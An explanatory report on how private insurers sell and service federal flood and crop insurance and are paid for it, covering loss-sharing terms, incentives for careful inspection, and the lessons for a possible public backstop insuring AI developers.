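# Private insurers as servicing agents in US federal flood and crop insurance, and the case of AI developers

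## Why the government hires private insurers

The United States government runs two large insurance programs that most customers deal with through a private company. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) manages the National Flood Insurance Program, which covers homes and businesses against flooding. Federal crop insurance covers farmers against poor harvests and falling revenue. It belongs to the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation, a government corporation within the Department of Agriculture (USDA), and the department's Risk Management Agency administers it. In both programs, a private company sells the policy, collects the premium and sends someone to inspect the damage. Crop insurers also pay part of the claims from their own funds, but flood insurers do not.

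### Premiums, claims and reinsurance

An insurer collects premiums from its customers and pays their claims if a flood or drought causes losses. Suppose it charges 100 homeowners $1,000 each, for a total of $100,000. If claims for the year come to $80,000, its loss ratio (claims divided by premiums) is 80 percent and it has an underwriting gain of $20,000. An ordinary insurer's commissions, salaries and profit must come out of that gain. If a storm pushes claims to $150,000, the loss ratio is 150 percent and the insurer has an underwriting loss of $50,000.

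Reinsurance is insurance for insurers. The company in the example might cede half of its business to a reinsurer, which then receives $50,000 of the premium and covers half of every claim. In the storm year, each loses $25,000. The homeowners' contract is still with the first company, the primary insurer, which has to pay their claims in full and then collect the reinsurer's half. The part of the premium that the primary insurer keeps, and for which it still bears the risk, is its retained premium.

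These words mean the same thing in the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation's *Standard Reinsurance Agreement* (SRA, 2026), which every private crop insurer signs each year. In its example, $1 of losses on 50 cents of premium is a loss ratio of 200 percent. But the government corporation, not the insurer, sets that premium.

Under the crop insurance agreement, the private company is the primary insurer, and the farmer's contract is with that company. The government corporation reinsures the company, according to the Risk Management Agency's *Reinsurance Agreements* page. A flood insurer also issues policies under its own name, but it needs no reinsurer for them because it does not bear the losses.

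### Four jobs and who does them

Providing insurance involves selling policies, assessing risk, handling claims and bearing losses. Assessing risk means judging how likely and how large an applicant's losses are, then pricing or refusing cover accordingly. A homeowner's fire insurer normally does all of this or is responsible for whoever does, whereas the federal programs split the work among different parties.

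| Job | Ordinary private policy | Federal flood insurance | Federal crop insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | Insurer, through agents | Mostly private companies, through agents | Private companies, through agents |
| Risk assessment | Insurer | FEMA sets the rates; companies check eligibility | The government corporation sets premiums; companies check eligibility and have some choice over which risks to keep |
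| Claims handling | Insurer | Mostly private companies | Private companies |
| Bearing losses | Insurer and its reinsurers | Federal government | Private companies and the government corporation |

The flood companies in the table belong to a program called Write Your Own (WYO), so named because the companies write federal policies under their own names. In the spring of 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025), 47 WYO companies handled 87.6 percent of nearly 4.7 million policies. A contractor, the Direct Servicing Agent, serviced the rest for FEMA. Many policyholders deal only with the company or the contractor and may not know that their insurance comes from FEMA. According to FEMA, the companies receive an expense allowance, and the federal government remains responsible for underwriting losses.

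The risk assessment row needs careful reading because people in insurance use "underwriting" to mean both judging a risk and doing the paperwork to accept it. In the federal programs, the companies do much of the paperwork but little of the judging. They mostly check eligibility, confirming that an applicant meets the program's rules at a price the government has already fixed. The crop agreement's definition of an inspection is a fair example of this work. The inspector verifies that documents arrived on time, that the farmer qualifies, that the crop is in the ground and that the reported farming practice is a good one, none of which requires an opinion on whether the premium is right.

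Even a WYO company's power to refuse an applicant protects nobody's money, because the government bears the risk either way. When FEMA set out rules for the companies in the Federal Register (1985), the government's daily record of regulations, one of its regional directors asked why a company could turn away a property that the program was willing to insure. FEMA answered that state law gives insurers that right, and that the owner could buy the same cover directly from the program.

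Crop insurers have more discretion than flood insurers. The Congressional Research Service's *Renegotiation of the Standard Reinsurance Agreement (SRA) for Federal Crop Insurance* explains that, under the agreement that took effect in 2010, they could not turn away eligible farmers but could transfer to the government much of the risk on policies they considered dangerous. That choice is a form of risk assessment, though it determines who carries a farmer's risk, not what the farmer pays.

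### From a pool of insurers to Write Your Own

Private companies began selling flood insurance without government help in 1895, but the Mississippi floods of 1927 and further losses in 1928 drove them out of the market, according to the National Research Council's *Affordability of National Flood Insurance Program Premiums* (2015). Disaster relief replaced insurance. In 1951 President Truman proposed private flood insurance backed by government reinsurance, so that relief would no longer be necessary, but Congress did not pass his bill. Congress passed a flood insurance law in 1956 but never funded it.

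The National Flood Insurance Act of 1968 finally created a working program, which was meant to make insurers partners in the risk through a pool. A company could join as a risk bearer, sharing the pool's profits and losses, or as a "fiscal agent" that sold and serviced policies for a fee. A Senate committee explained that the fee-only role would let small companies with little capital take part. The pool is gone, but FEMA's *WYO Financial Assistance/Subsidy Arrangement* (2026), in force since December 1, still uses the term. It authorizes every participating company, large or small, to act as a fiscal agent of the federal government. The fiscal agents of 1968 were instead to work for the private companies with money in the pool.

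The pool, called the National Flood Insurers Association, signed its agreement with the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in June 1969. The government still assessed the risk itself. According to the congressional audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO 1979), HUD's insurance office set premium rates, decided which areas were eligible and reinsured the insurers, while the pool sold policies, collected premiums and settled claims.

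The pool's members bore some risk, but little. The Heritage Foundation's *National Flood Insurance* (1977), a paper in favor of keeping the arrangement, put the capital at stake at $48 million from 132 companies. Each year the pool could take up to 5 percent of policyholders' premiums as an allowance, and anything above that went into a reserve. Member companies had to pay losses from their own capital only if a bad year used up both the allowance and the reserve. GAO (1978) found that this never happened in eight years, and by June 1977 the reserve stood at $43 million. The pool estimated that $260 million of flood losses in fiscal 1978 would have cost its members about $10.5 million, or about 4 percent of the total.

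The partnership ended because HUD and the pool disagreed, first over control and then over cost. HUD wanted to approve the pool's operating budget, have it put servicing contracts out to bid, and have the final say on policy. By October 1977 the two sides had a draft agreement covering these points, but HUD Secretary Patricia Harris chose Electronic Data Systems (EDS), a data-processing firm, because it offered to run the program for about $15 million a year less. GAO reworked the figures and found the saving supportable, although about $3.5 million of it was state premium tax that a purely federal program did not owe. Another part of the saving arose because EDS took a fixed fee of about $1.1 million and shared no losses, while the pool's allowance was about $5.4 million, which GAO treated as the cost of having the industry share losses.

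EDS took over on January 1, 1978, and the program relied solely on the contractor model for less than six years. FEMA, which had inherited the program in 1979, opened talks with the insurance industry in September 1981, and the first WYO policies went on sale in November 1983. This time, insurers did not have to put up capital. Forty-eight companies signed up in the first year, though only twelve began writing policies. By April 1985, more than 215 had signed up.

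### The crop program

Crop insurance moved in the opposite direction, from government sellers to private companies with money at risk. Congress created the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation in 1938 as an experiment, in response to the Depression and the Dust Bowl. For four decades it insured mainly major crops in the main regions that grew them. The Federal Crop Insurance Act of 1980 extended cover to many more crops and places. It also brought in private companies to sell the policies and share the risk, and the government corporation reinsured them. As with floods, Congress hoped that insured people would need less disaster aid.

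In 1995 the department was still delivering catastrophic cover, the most basic kind, alongside the companies. GAO's *Crop Insurance* (1997) compared the cost of the two channels in that year. By 2010 sixteen approved companies sold and serviced all the policies.

### The reasons offered

The insurers' pool made the fullest case for using private companies in November 1977, when it was about to lose the work. It argued that agents, adjusters and mortgage lenders do not specialize in floods and need a local office to turn to, and that insurance companies can call on reserves of trained staff after a disaster. It also argued that it had an incentive to sell policies because its allowance rose with premiums, while a contractor on a fixed fee would have no such incentive. GAO compared the two systems a few months later and found that service to policyholders was similar, but agents' associations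 told it that some agents would rather deal with the industry than with the government.

FEMA adopted much the same reasoning for Write Your Own. It wanted the companies' marketing to bring in more policies and their experience to improve service. It could also cite the 1968 act, in which Congress had asked for private insurers to run the program as far as practicable. GAO's *Flood Insurance* (2009) attributes the change to customer complaints and stagnant policy growth.

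The growth argument is weaker than it sounds. The American Institutes for Research's *A Chronology of Major Events Affecting the National Flood Insurance Program* (2005) records about 1.2 million policies when the pool closed and about 2 million three years later, so the program grew by two thirds under the contractor. The number then fell to 1.86 million by November 1982. Government auditors at the time linked the fall to the rate increase of January 1981, with a poor housing market and a run of quiet flood years as other possible causes. A company selling under its own name would have had to charge the same higher rates.

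It is also unclear how much the companies contributed to the later growth. By September 2008 about 90 of them handled 97 percent of nearly 5.6 million policies, but GAO found that most companies offered flood insurance when a customer asked for it and did not market it as a main line of business. GAO also found that sales tended to rise after floods.

The argument for hiring private insurers had little to do with judging risk. The government wanted their agents, adjusters and customer service, and it drew the flood maps and set the rates itself. Both programs are therefore much stronger precedents for hiring companies to sell policies and handle claims than for relying on their judgment about which risks are dangerous.

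### Paying for care that nobody can see

Two old insurance problems, moral hazard and adverse selection, can affect any arrangement in which the government hires private insurers. Moral hazard is taking less care because someone else bears the loss, as when a homeowner with full flood cover leaves a new furnace in the basement. Adverse selection is the tendency of the better-informed party to pass the worse risks to the other. For example, a homeowner who has seen water in the basement is more eager to buy flood insurance than a neighbor who has not. A crop insurer that knows its farmers and can choose which policies to share with the government can likewise pass on the worse risks.

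Both problems also arise between a public insurer and its servicing agent, the private company that sells policies, checks applications or handles claims for it. In November 1977 a consulting firm, the Actuarial Research Corporation, warned that claim payments could change significantly if a contractor cared more about processing claims efficiently than about the amounts it paid. Such a contractor would save its own money on processing while paying claims with the government's money.

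Some invented numbers show the size of the difficulty. Suppose that a proper inspection costs the agent $200, and that one inspection in twenty uncovers a problem that would otherwise lead to a $10,000 loss. Each inspection then saves $500 on average and is well worth doing. An agent on a flat fee gains $200 by skipping it and loses nothing. If the agent must pay a fraction *s* of all claims from its own capital (its loss share), the inspection saves it *s* × $500, which covers the cost only when *s* is above 40 percent. More generally, an inspection that costs *c* and prevents an expected loss of *B* pays for itself only when

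*s* > *c* / *B*.

A small loss share can therefore leave the agent's behavior unchanged. Fear of losing the contract or its reputation may also give the agent some incentive to inspect carefully, and so may audits. If the public insurer re-checks one file in ten, a penalty of more than $2,000 for each skipped inspection it finds would make skipping unprofitable, provided that a re-check can tell a careful inspection from a careless one.

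The government often cannot observe how careful an insurer is, and results are a poor substitute. A flood insurer has few claims in a dry year and thousands after a hurricane, however careful it is. Paying the insurer a percentage of premium, as the pool's defenders favored, rewards it for selling policies but not for finding reasons to refuse them.

This problem would be harder for a public reinsurer of AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. If Congress created a backstop, a promise to pay losses beyond what private insurers cover, someone would have to judge how likely each developer was to cause a very large loss and set prices or conditions to match. The government might seek that expertise from insurers and reinsurers, some of whom would perhaps take the work for a fee but decline to risk their own capital on their judgments. A firm's ability to sell flood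 policies doesn't show that it would examine a developer closely under those terms, and refuse coverage or charge more when it should.

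## How flood insurers are paid and what they do

Every Write Your Own company works under the same contract, the Financial Assistance/Subsidy Arrangement, which FEMA publishes each year. An insurer can accept its terms or stay out. The text FEMA posted for fiscal year 2027 gives two start dates, December 1, 2026 on the cover and October 1 in the article on when the agreement begins. If the December date is right, the previous year's agreement could fill the two months in between, since *Assistance to Private Sector Property Insurers, Notice of FY 2026 Arrangement* (2025) allows FEMA to extend that agreement if it publishes the next one late.

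### From application to policy

Most customers start with an insurance agent, who records the building's details and sends the application to the company. The company checks that the building is eligible, works out the premium under FEMA's rating procedures and issues the policy, all within 15 business days. If information or money is missing, the company has 10 business days to ask for it.

FEMA sets the rates and the policy terms. According to FEMA's *Revisions to Methodology for Payments to Write Your Own (WYO) Companies* (2019), both are the same whether the customer buys from a company or directly from the program. A company cannot charge more for a basement it thinks will flood or give a discount to a careful owner.

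The company's remaining discretion is mostly over business decisions. It decides whether to join the program, which communities to sell in, how much to pay its agents and which outside firms to hire. It can also sell its own private flood insurance, but it has to keep the two businesses' money separate, and FEMA forbids it to use non-public data from the federal program for anything else. Without that rule, a company could search federal records for the safest houses and offer their owners its own policies, leaving the government to insure the riskier ones.

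Since October 20, 2026, customers have also been able to buy a policy online at Floodsmart.gov. According to Insurance Journal's *FEMA Launches Online Purchasing for Flood Insurance Policies* (2026), the customer enters the address, the type of foundation and construction, the elevation, and the location of heating and cooling equipment. The site returns a quote, which the customer can accept there or take to an agent. An earlier version gave quotes, but FEMA then directed customers to insurers to buy the policy.

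In its announcement, reprinted in San Bernardino American News' *Easily Prepare for Floods* (2026), FEMA did not specify who issues or services policies bought online. If they all go to the program's own contractor, WYO companies will earn nothing from them. Either way, a website can now price a federal flood policy in minutes from a few facts, so pricing depends little on the companies' expertise in judging risk.

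### What the company keeps from the premium

The customer pays the company, but the premium is federal money from the start. The company has to hold it in a separate bank account. It deducts its allowances, pays claims and refunds from the account, and sends the Treasury whatever it does not need for current expenses.

The first deduction is 15 percent of premium, for the agents and brokers who sell the policies. FEMA limits what the company may retain but lets it settle commissions with its agents. A company that pays its agents 12 percent can put the other 3 percentage points toward related expenses. *State of the Flood Insurance Market* (Clark, 2026), a presentation for the insurance broker Marsh, describes the 15 percent as a cap on agents' commissions, which is not strictly accurate. Companies must report their average commission rates in each state to FEMA.

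The second deduction is an operating allowance for marketing, administration and state premium taxes. FEMA does not calculate it from what flood insurance costs to run. Instead it takes the average expenses of insurers across the country in five other kinds of property insurance: fire, homeowners, farmowners, commercial property, and "allied lines" such as wind and hail cover. For each kind it adds up three categories of expense (general expenses, taxes, and the costs of acquiring business other than commissions) and divides by premium. It then averages the five results, giving more weight to the kinds with more premium:

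*a* = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + *w*₃*e*₃ + *w*₄*e*₄ + *w*₅*e*₅

Here *a* is the allowance as a share of flood premium, each *e* is the expense ratio for one kind of insurance, and each *w* is that kind's share of the five kinds' combined premium. FEMA gave an invented example with expense ratios of 2.6, 9, 11, 13 and 5 percent and weights of 25, 25, 25, 15 and 10 percent, which produce an allowance of 8.1 percent. The real allowance has been higher. In 2019, when FEMA also averaged the result over five years, the operating allowance was 15 percent of premium and the agents' allowance was another 15 percent, for a total of 30 percent. Between 2009 and 2018 the total ranged from 29.8 to 30.9 percent, which included an extra percentage point that FEMA allowed for the complexity of flood policies and later dropped.

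A company's own flood expenses don't directly affect this allowance, so it keeps any savings from processing applications more cheaply and bears any extra cost of checking them. FEMA defended the method by arguing that the five kinds of insurance resemble flood insurance most closely and that data on flood expenses were unreliable. Congress had told FEMA in 2012 to switch to actual flood expenses, and in 2019 FEMA asked for comments on how to do so. The 2027 Arrangement still uses the five other kinds of insurance.

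After the year ends, FEMA can add a growth and retention bonus for companies that meet its marketing goals. Total bonuses cannot exceed 2 percent of the premium that all WYO companies collect. Before 2019 each company's bonus was also limited to 2 percent of its own premium, but now a company that outperforms the others can earn more than 2 percent. Clark puts the program's written premium at $4.43 billion as of May 2026 and the WYO companies' share of policies at about 88 percent. If their share of premium is similar, the bonuses can total at most about $78 million.

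### When a flood damages the house

After a flood, the policyholder reports the loss and the company assigns an adjuster to inspect the damage. An independent adjuster must hold a Flood Control Number from FEMA or belong to FEMA's program for extra adjusters. Once the final report arrives, the company has seven business days to examine the file and another seven to process the payment. Its average time from the notice of loss to the end of the examination must be no more than 45 calendar days.

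The company has more room for judgment in handling claims than in selling policies. For example, it has to decide, under FEMA's claims manual, whether floodwater cracked a foundation or the crack was already there. FEMA is bound by the company's payment unless the policyholder appeals, though it can also reinspect the damage. The company pays claims first from the premiums in its federal account and then from the National Flood Insurance Fund, which it can draw on every day if necessary.

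FEMA pays separately for claims handling, in three parts. The adjuster's fee depends mainly on the size of the claim. An overhead fee covers expenses not tied to any one claim, such as head-office staff and field offices. FEMA also reimburses the actual cost of special expenses, such as an engineer's report or a lawyer's bill. The 2027 Arrangement leaves the adjuster and overhead rates to separate schedules, so the figures below come from the 2017 schedules that FEMA published in its 2019 notice.

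The overhead fee used to be 3.3 percent of losses. Hurricane Katrina exposed the weakness of that formula: with so much severe damage in one area, the fee produced what FEMA called significant overpayments. FEMA eventually moved to a fee of 0.9 percent of premium plus 1.5 percent of losses. For a company with premium *P* and losses *L*, the old and new fees are equal when

0.033*L* = 0.009*P* + 0.015*L*,

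or when losses are half of premium. The new formula pays more than the old one in quieter years and less in worse ones. A company with $100 million of premium would receive $900,000 in a year with no losses, when the old formula would have paid nothing. If a hurricane caused $1 billion of losses, it would receive $15.9 million instead of $33 million.

### One policy and one claim in dollars

In this example, a homeowner pays a premium of $1,000, close to the average of about $980 that Clark's totals imply. The example leaves out surcharges and the growth bonus, and assumes that the 2019 operating allowance and the 2017 claims fees still apply.

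| Item | Calculation | Amount | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | | $1,000 | Assumed |
| Agents' allowance | 15% of premium | $150 | 2027 Arrangement |
| Operating allowance | 15% of premium | $150 | Assumed, at the 2019 rate |
| Overhead fee, premium part | 0.9% of premium | $9 | Assumed, at the 2017 rate |
| Left for the government | | $691 | |
| Claim | | $60,000 | Assumed |
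| Adjuster's fee | 3.4% of claim | $2,040 | Assumed, at the 2017 rate |
| Overhead fee, claim part | 1.5% of claim | $900 | Assumed, at the 2017 rate |

In a year without a flood, the company receives $309, out of which it pays the agent, and the government keeps $691. If a flood causes $60,000 of covered damage, the company receives another $900 and the adjuster's fee is $2,040, so the government loses $62,249 on the policy for the year.

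Under these schedules, the adjuster and the company earn more when a second inspection raises a claim and less when it lowers one. Suppose a second inspection shows that $10,000 of the damage was there before the flood. The claim falls to $50,000, and the government saves $10,440, including lower fees. The adjuster's fee drops by $290 and the company's overhead fee by $150, and the company may also have to cover the staff time for the extra check. If the second inspection instead finds $10,000 of flood damage that the first one missed, the adjuster's fee rises by $340 and the overhead fee by $150.

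The 2017 fee schedule for adjusters also has some steep steps. An adjuster receives $395 for a claim closed without payment and $1,275 for one paid at $20,000. The fee is $3,400 for a claim of exactly $100,000 and $4,250 for a claim one cent larger. A rising scale is reasonable because larger claims usually take more work. It does not show that adjusters inflate claims, but FEMA cannot count on the fee to discourage them from doing so.

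### What the payments reward

The table sets out what makes each payment rise and how careful work affects it.

| Payment | Rises with | Effect of careful work |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' and operating allowances | Premium sold | Lower if a check rules out an applicant; higher if it finds that the premium was too low |
| Growth and retention bonus | Meeting marketing goals | No direct effect |
| Overhead claims fee | Premium and losses | Lower if the company refuses to pay for damage that the policy does not cover |
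| Adjuster's fee | Size of the claim | Also lower if the adjuster rules out damage |
| Special claims expenses | Actual cost | Pays for expert help, without a profit |

No payment rises with the quality of the work. Rating comes closest to rewarding care, since a company that finds a premium $200 too low keeps about $60 of the extra premium, including the agent's share. But if it finds that the building is ineligible, it loses about $300 in allowances on a $1,000 policy. Paying for an engineer at cost is sensible because it removes one reason to skip a difficult inspection, though the company still has no financial stake in what the inspection finds.

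A Write Your Own (WYO) company bears none of the insured losses, so an inspection can't save it money on claims. The Arrangement relies partly on the threat of losing the business, because FEMA can cancel a company's contract on 30 days' notice for a material failure to follow the rules, and it can decline to renew.

The pay formula may change. In May 2026 the FEMA Review Council, a task force that the president set up, recommended revising WYO companies' compensation, according to Clark. It also recommended giving private insurers a larger role in covering flood risk.

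### When federal money runs short

If the government does not have enough money for claims, FEMA must order the companies to stop paying them until the money is available. The companies do not have to use their own funds in the meantime. When FEMA added this rule to an earlier Arrangement, it described the rule as consistent with its existing policy (FEMA 2009). The homeowner in the example would have to wait for the $60,000, even though a solvent insurance company's name is on the policy.

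The Arrangement makes the company solely responsible for its obligations to the policyholder and labels the federal government a guarantor. But in practice federal money pays every valid claim, and the company can stop paying if that money runs out. FEMA buys some private reinsurance for the program, but this does not put the WYO companies' capital at risk.

The program also needs Congress to keep renewing its authority to operate. The current extension runs through December 11, 2026, according to the home builders' trade association NAHB in *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11* (2026). Hemenway (2026), in *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December*, puts the deadline at midnight on December 12, presumably the start of that day, and reports a Congressional Research Service count of 36 short-term extensions since the end of fiscal 2017.

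A lapse in the program's authority affects sales before it affects claims. During the 43-day government shutdown that ended in November 2025, Hemenway writes, the program did not sell or renew any policies. FEMA could still pay claims from the money it had, but the amount it could borrow from the Treasury fell from more than $30 billion to $1 billion. Under the 2027 Arrangement, FEMA can order companies to stop issuing policies as soon as authority lapses, while existing policies run to the end of their term. A company would then lose the allowances on new business but still have to service its existing customers.

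### Who pays for mistakes and lawsuits

A policyholder who disputes a claim in court sues the company, because the Arrangement rules out the government as a party to the case. The company must follow FEMA's litigation manual in its defense. If the dispute falls within the scope of the Arrangement and the company follows the rules, FEMA reimburses the legal costs and federal funds pay the judgment or settlement.

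FEMA will not pay in cases about an agent's or broker's negligence, or where the company acted far outside the Arrangement, for example by recklessly disregarding its duties. It also refuses to pay when its interests differ from the company's, including over whether to settle. Foley & Lardner's *Fiscal Year 2026 Changes to the NFIP WYO Financial Assistance/Subsidy Arrangement* identifies two more exceptions, which FEMA added in 2026 and kept in the 2027 text. A company bears the cost if it fails to answer a lawsuit and loses by default, or if it fails to move a case from state to federal court in time.

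FEMA is more lenient when ordinary negligence leads to a claim against the company but no lawsuit. It will consider reimbursing the company if the company takes all reasonable steps to correct the mistake and limit the cost.

The Arrangement is much stricter about mortgage lenders. Suppose the house in the example has a mortgage, and the company knows about the lender but sends the whole $60,000 to the homeowner. If the lender turns out to be entitled to part of the money, the company has to pay that part again from its own funds. It also has to protect the government against any claim by the lender.

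That clause makes the company pay from its own funds if it fails at a specific task, so it is a useful model for anyone drafting a servicing contract. But it works because the mistake is easy to prove, since the company either knew about the lender or did not. A missed court deadline is also easy to prove. A similar clause for poor judgments about how much damage the flood caused would be much harder to write, and FEMA has not tried to make companies pay for every such error.

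### The firms behind the companies

Many WYO companies hire a vendor to do much of the work. FEMA's definition of a vendor includes firms that issue policies, calculate and collect premiums, handle claims and answer customers' questions. A homeowner may therefore buy from a well-known insurer, deal with a vendor about the policy and meet an independent adjuster after a flood, while the government pays for the damage.

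FEMA's contract is only with the insurer. The vendor has no rights under it, and the insurer must make sure the vendor follows the law and FEMA's rules. FEMA added a definition of vendors and a requirement for a vendor oversight plan to its 2026 agreement, and both remain in force. Each insurer that uses a vendor must tell FEMA which tasks it has handed over and how it will supervise them.

The Arrangement does not set the vendor's pay. An insurer could, for example, pay a fixed price for each policy, and the vendor would earn more by processing files quickly, regardless of how the claims turned out. The insurer could add penalties for mistakes, but it has little reason to spend money preventing overpayments that the government will cover. FEMA can ask about supervision because it requires a plan, but it still has to check the files to know whether the supervision works.

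## How crop insurers share gains and losses

How much a crop insurer can gain or lose in a farming year depends on its Standard Reinsurance Agreement (SRA) with the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation. The 2027 agreement runs from July 1, 2026, to June 30, 2027. It covers only crops, and livestock has a separate agreement.

### Accepting every farmer

A company can choose which states to work in, but once it sells a policy in a state, it has to offer the program's standard plans for every crop insurable there and accept every eligible farmer who applies. It can't drop a farmer after a run of bad harvests unless it leaves the state or the government corporation agrees.

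Every company charges a given farmer the same federal premium for the same policy. The agreement forbids almost all rebates, so a company generally can't give money back to farmers it considers low-risk.

The agreement defines "underwriting" as the company's determination that "all terms and conditions of eligibility and coverage have been met". The company has good reason to check eligibility, because a policy that fails the test normally gets no reinsurance and no subsidy.

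Some farms are bad risks at the federal price, and a company that could neither refuse them nor charge them more might stay out of a state. *Portfolio Allocation and Alternative Structures of the Standard Reinsurance Agreement* (Vedenov, Miranda and colleagues, 2006) describes how the agreement addresses this by letting the company sort its policies into funds that share gains and losses differently.

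### Choosing a fund for each policy

Each company has two funds in every state where it sells, the Assigned Risk Fund and the Commercial Fund. It has until about 30 days after a crop's sales deadline to put a policy in the Assigned Risk Fund. Otherwise the policy goes into the Commercial Fund.

In the Assigned Risk Fund, the company keeps 20 percent of the premium and the same share of claims, and cedes the rest to the government corporation. It can place up to 75 percent of its premium from a state in this fund. In the Commercial Fund, it can keep between 35 and 100 percent, in steps of 5 percentage points. It sets that percentage for each state in the operating plan that the government corporation approves, so it can't adjust the percentage later in response to the weather.

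So far this is ordinary proportional reinsurance. But the government also shares the gain or loss on the premium the company keeps, at rates that depend on the fund's loss ratio in that state. The table gives the company's share within each loss-ratio band.

| Loss ratio | Commercial Fund, State Group 1 | Commercial Fund, State Groups 2 and 3 | Assigned Risk Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain below 50% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
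| Gain from 50% to 65% | 40% | 40% | 13.5% |
| Gain from 65% to 100% | 75% | 97.5% | 22.5% |
| Loss from 100% to 160% | 65% | 42.5% | 7.5% |
| Loss from 160% to 220% | 45% | 20% | 6% |
| Loss from 220% to 500% | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Loss above 500% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

State Group 1 consists of Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Minnesota and Nebraska. According to GAO, crop insurance has historically been most profitable in these states. Group 2 has 28 states, including Texas and Kansas, and Group 3 has the other 17, many of them in the Northeast.

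The bands work like income tax brackets, with each percentage applying only to the part of the gain or loss inside its band. If *R* is the premium that the company retains, *wᵢ* is the part of band *i* that the loss ratio covers, and *sᵢ* is the company's share in that band, its gain or loss is

*R* × (*s*₁*w*₁ + *s*₂*w*₂ + …).

### An example with $100 million of premium

Suppose a company collects $100 million of premium in a Group 2 state. It either keeps all of it in the Commercial Fund or puts the policies in the Assigned Risk Fund and keeps $20 million. (The 75 percent limit would allow the second choice only if the company had at least another $33.3 million of premium in the state.)

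| Loss ratio | Commercial Fund, fully retained | Assigned Risk Fund |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $100m × 30% × 97.5% = **$29.25m gain** | $20m × 30% × 22.5% = **$1.35m gain** |
| 130% | $100m × 30% × 42.5% = **$12.75m loss** | $20m × 30% × 7.5% = **$0.45m loss** |
| 180% | $100m × (60% × 42.5% + 20% × 20%) = **$29.5m loss** | $20m × (60% × 7.5% + 20% × 6%) = **$1.14m loss** |

At a loss ratio of 180 percent, claims exceed premium by $80 million. The government bears $50.5 million of that if the policies are in the Commercial Fund and $78.86 million if they are in the Assigned Risk Fund. The company pays nothing toward losses beyond a loss ratio of 500 percent, so it can lose at most $51.5 million in the Commercial Fund and $3.3 million in the Assigned Risk Fund.

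The last step is the net book quota share. The company adds up its results from all states and both funds and cedes 6.5 percent of the total to the government, whether it is a gain or a loss. If this were the company's only business, the $29.25 million gain would shrink to about $27.3 million and the $29.5 million loss to about $27.6 million. In years when the quota share produces an overall gain, the government returns some of it to companies according to how much they sell in Group 3 states.

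The formula can be checked against the USDA Risk Management Agency's *2024 Reinsurance Data* (2025). Commercial Fund policies in Kansas had $920.6 million of premium and a loss ratio of about 77 percent. Companies retained $860.7 million of that premium after the quota share. The formula gives a gain of $195.7 million if they are treated as a single company, and their actual gain was $194.1 million. In Louisiana, claims in the Assigned Risk Fund were about twice the premium, exceeding it by $85.3 million, and the companies bore only $1.04 million of that loss.

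### What the terms reward

The Commercial Fund terms for Group 2 give the company a much larger share of gains than of losses. If loss ratios of 70 and 130 percent are equally likely, premiums and claims balance on average, but the company still makes an average of $8.25 million a year on its $100 million of premium, at the government's expense. In a Group 1 state, the same two outcomes bring a gain of $22.5 million or a loss of $19.5 million, so the average gain is only $1.5 million.

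Ker and Ergün (2003), in *On the Revelation of Asymmetric Information of the Private Insurance Companies*, point out that federal premium rates, unlike the rates a private insurer would set, include no return on the insurer's capital. This is a reason to pay companies something for bearing risk, and the agreement provides that return through the way it divides gains and losses. A company can therefore expect a profit without picking good risks, as long as premiums roughly match claims over time.

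The terms also make the Commercial Fund attractive for policies that lose money on average. Suppose the $100 million of policies will have a loss ratio of either 70 or 180 percent. The company expects to do better in the Commercial Fund until the probability of the 180 percent loss ratio reaches almost 50 percent, when the average loss ratio is about 125 percent. A company that worried about large swings would move the policies at a lower probability.

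The funds also affect how much the company saves by preventing an unjustified claim. In the Commercial Fund in a Group 2 state, with full retention, each dollar of claims prevented saves the company 97.5 cents before the quota share if the fund's loss ratio is between 65 and 100 percent. The saving falls to 42.5 cents if the loss ratio is between 100 and 160 percent, and to at most 5 cents above 220 percent. In the Assigned Risk Fund it is never more than 4.5 cents. The $200 inspection in the earlier example, which prevents $500 of losses on average, pays for itself only if the company saves more than 40 cents per dollar of losses prevented. It would do so in the Commercial Fund in most ordinary years, but never in the Assigned Risk Fund.

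### Who gained and who lost

GAO found that from 2011 through 2022, companies kept about 79 percent of total premiums and had a net underwriting gain of $17.2 billion on them. The government had a net loss of $1.2 billion on the premiums that companies ceded to it. Across the whole program, premiums therefore exceeded claims by about $16 billion, which was less than the companies' gain.

In 2022 the government paid an average of about 62 percent of farmers' premiums, and the underwriting figures include that subsidy as premium.

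The companies had an underwriting loss in only one of the twelve years, 2012, when there was an extreme drought. That loss canceled out nearly all of their administrative subsidies for the year, and the government's net payment to them for running the program fell to $73 million. The average over the whole period was about $3 billion a year.

More recent results show how differently the two funds perform. The table combines the USDA Risk Management Agency's national totals for 2024 with those in its *2023 Reinsurance Data* (2024). The government's result is the total gain or loss minus the companies' gain or loss, and leaves out the subsidies the government paid.

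| Year and fund | Premium | Claims | Loss ratio | Companies | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Assigned Risk | $4.47bn | $6.15bn | 138% | $14m loss | $1.67bn loss |
| 2023 Commercial | $13.67bn | $11.24bn | 82% | $1.98bn gain | $0.45bn gain |
| 2024 Assigned Risk | $3.48bn | $4.16bn | 120% | $0.6m loss | $0.68bn loss |
| 2024 Commercial | $12.43bn | $8.97bn | 72% | $2.34bn gain | $1.11bn gain |

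In 2023 premiums exceeded claims by about $740 million, yet the companies gained $1.96 billion and the government lost $1.22 billion. The government gained about $430 million in 2024 because the Commercial Fund did so well that the government's small share of the fund's gain exceeded its losses on assigned risks. Companies chose to keep more than 99 percent of their Commercial Fund premium in 2024, before the quota share.

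### How much of the gain is skill

Companies clearly place worse policies in the Assigned Risk Fund, so they are sorting policies with some success. That doesn't mean they know much that the government doesn't. GAO attributes the companies' gains and the government's losses to the agreement's risk-sharing terms, and those terms can produce a gain in two separate ways.

Suppose a company has $200 million of premium in a Group 2 state and an average loss ratio of 100 percent. In the first case, every policy has a loss ratio of 70 percent in good years and 130 percent in bad years, and good and bad years are equally common. The policies are all alike, so the company can't sort better risks from worse ones. If it puts them all in the Commercial Fund, it gains an average of $16.5 million a year, because its share of the gains in good years is larger than its share of the losses in bad years.

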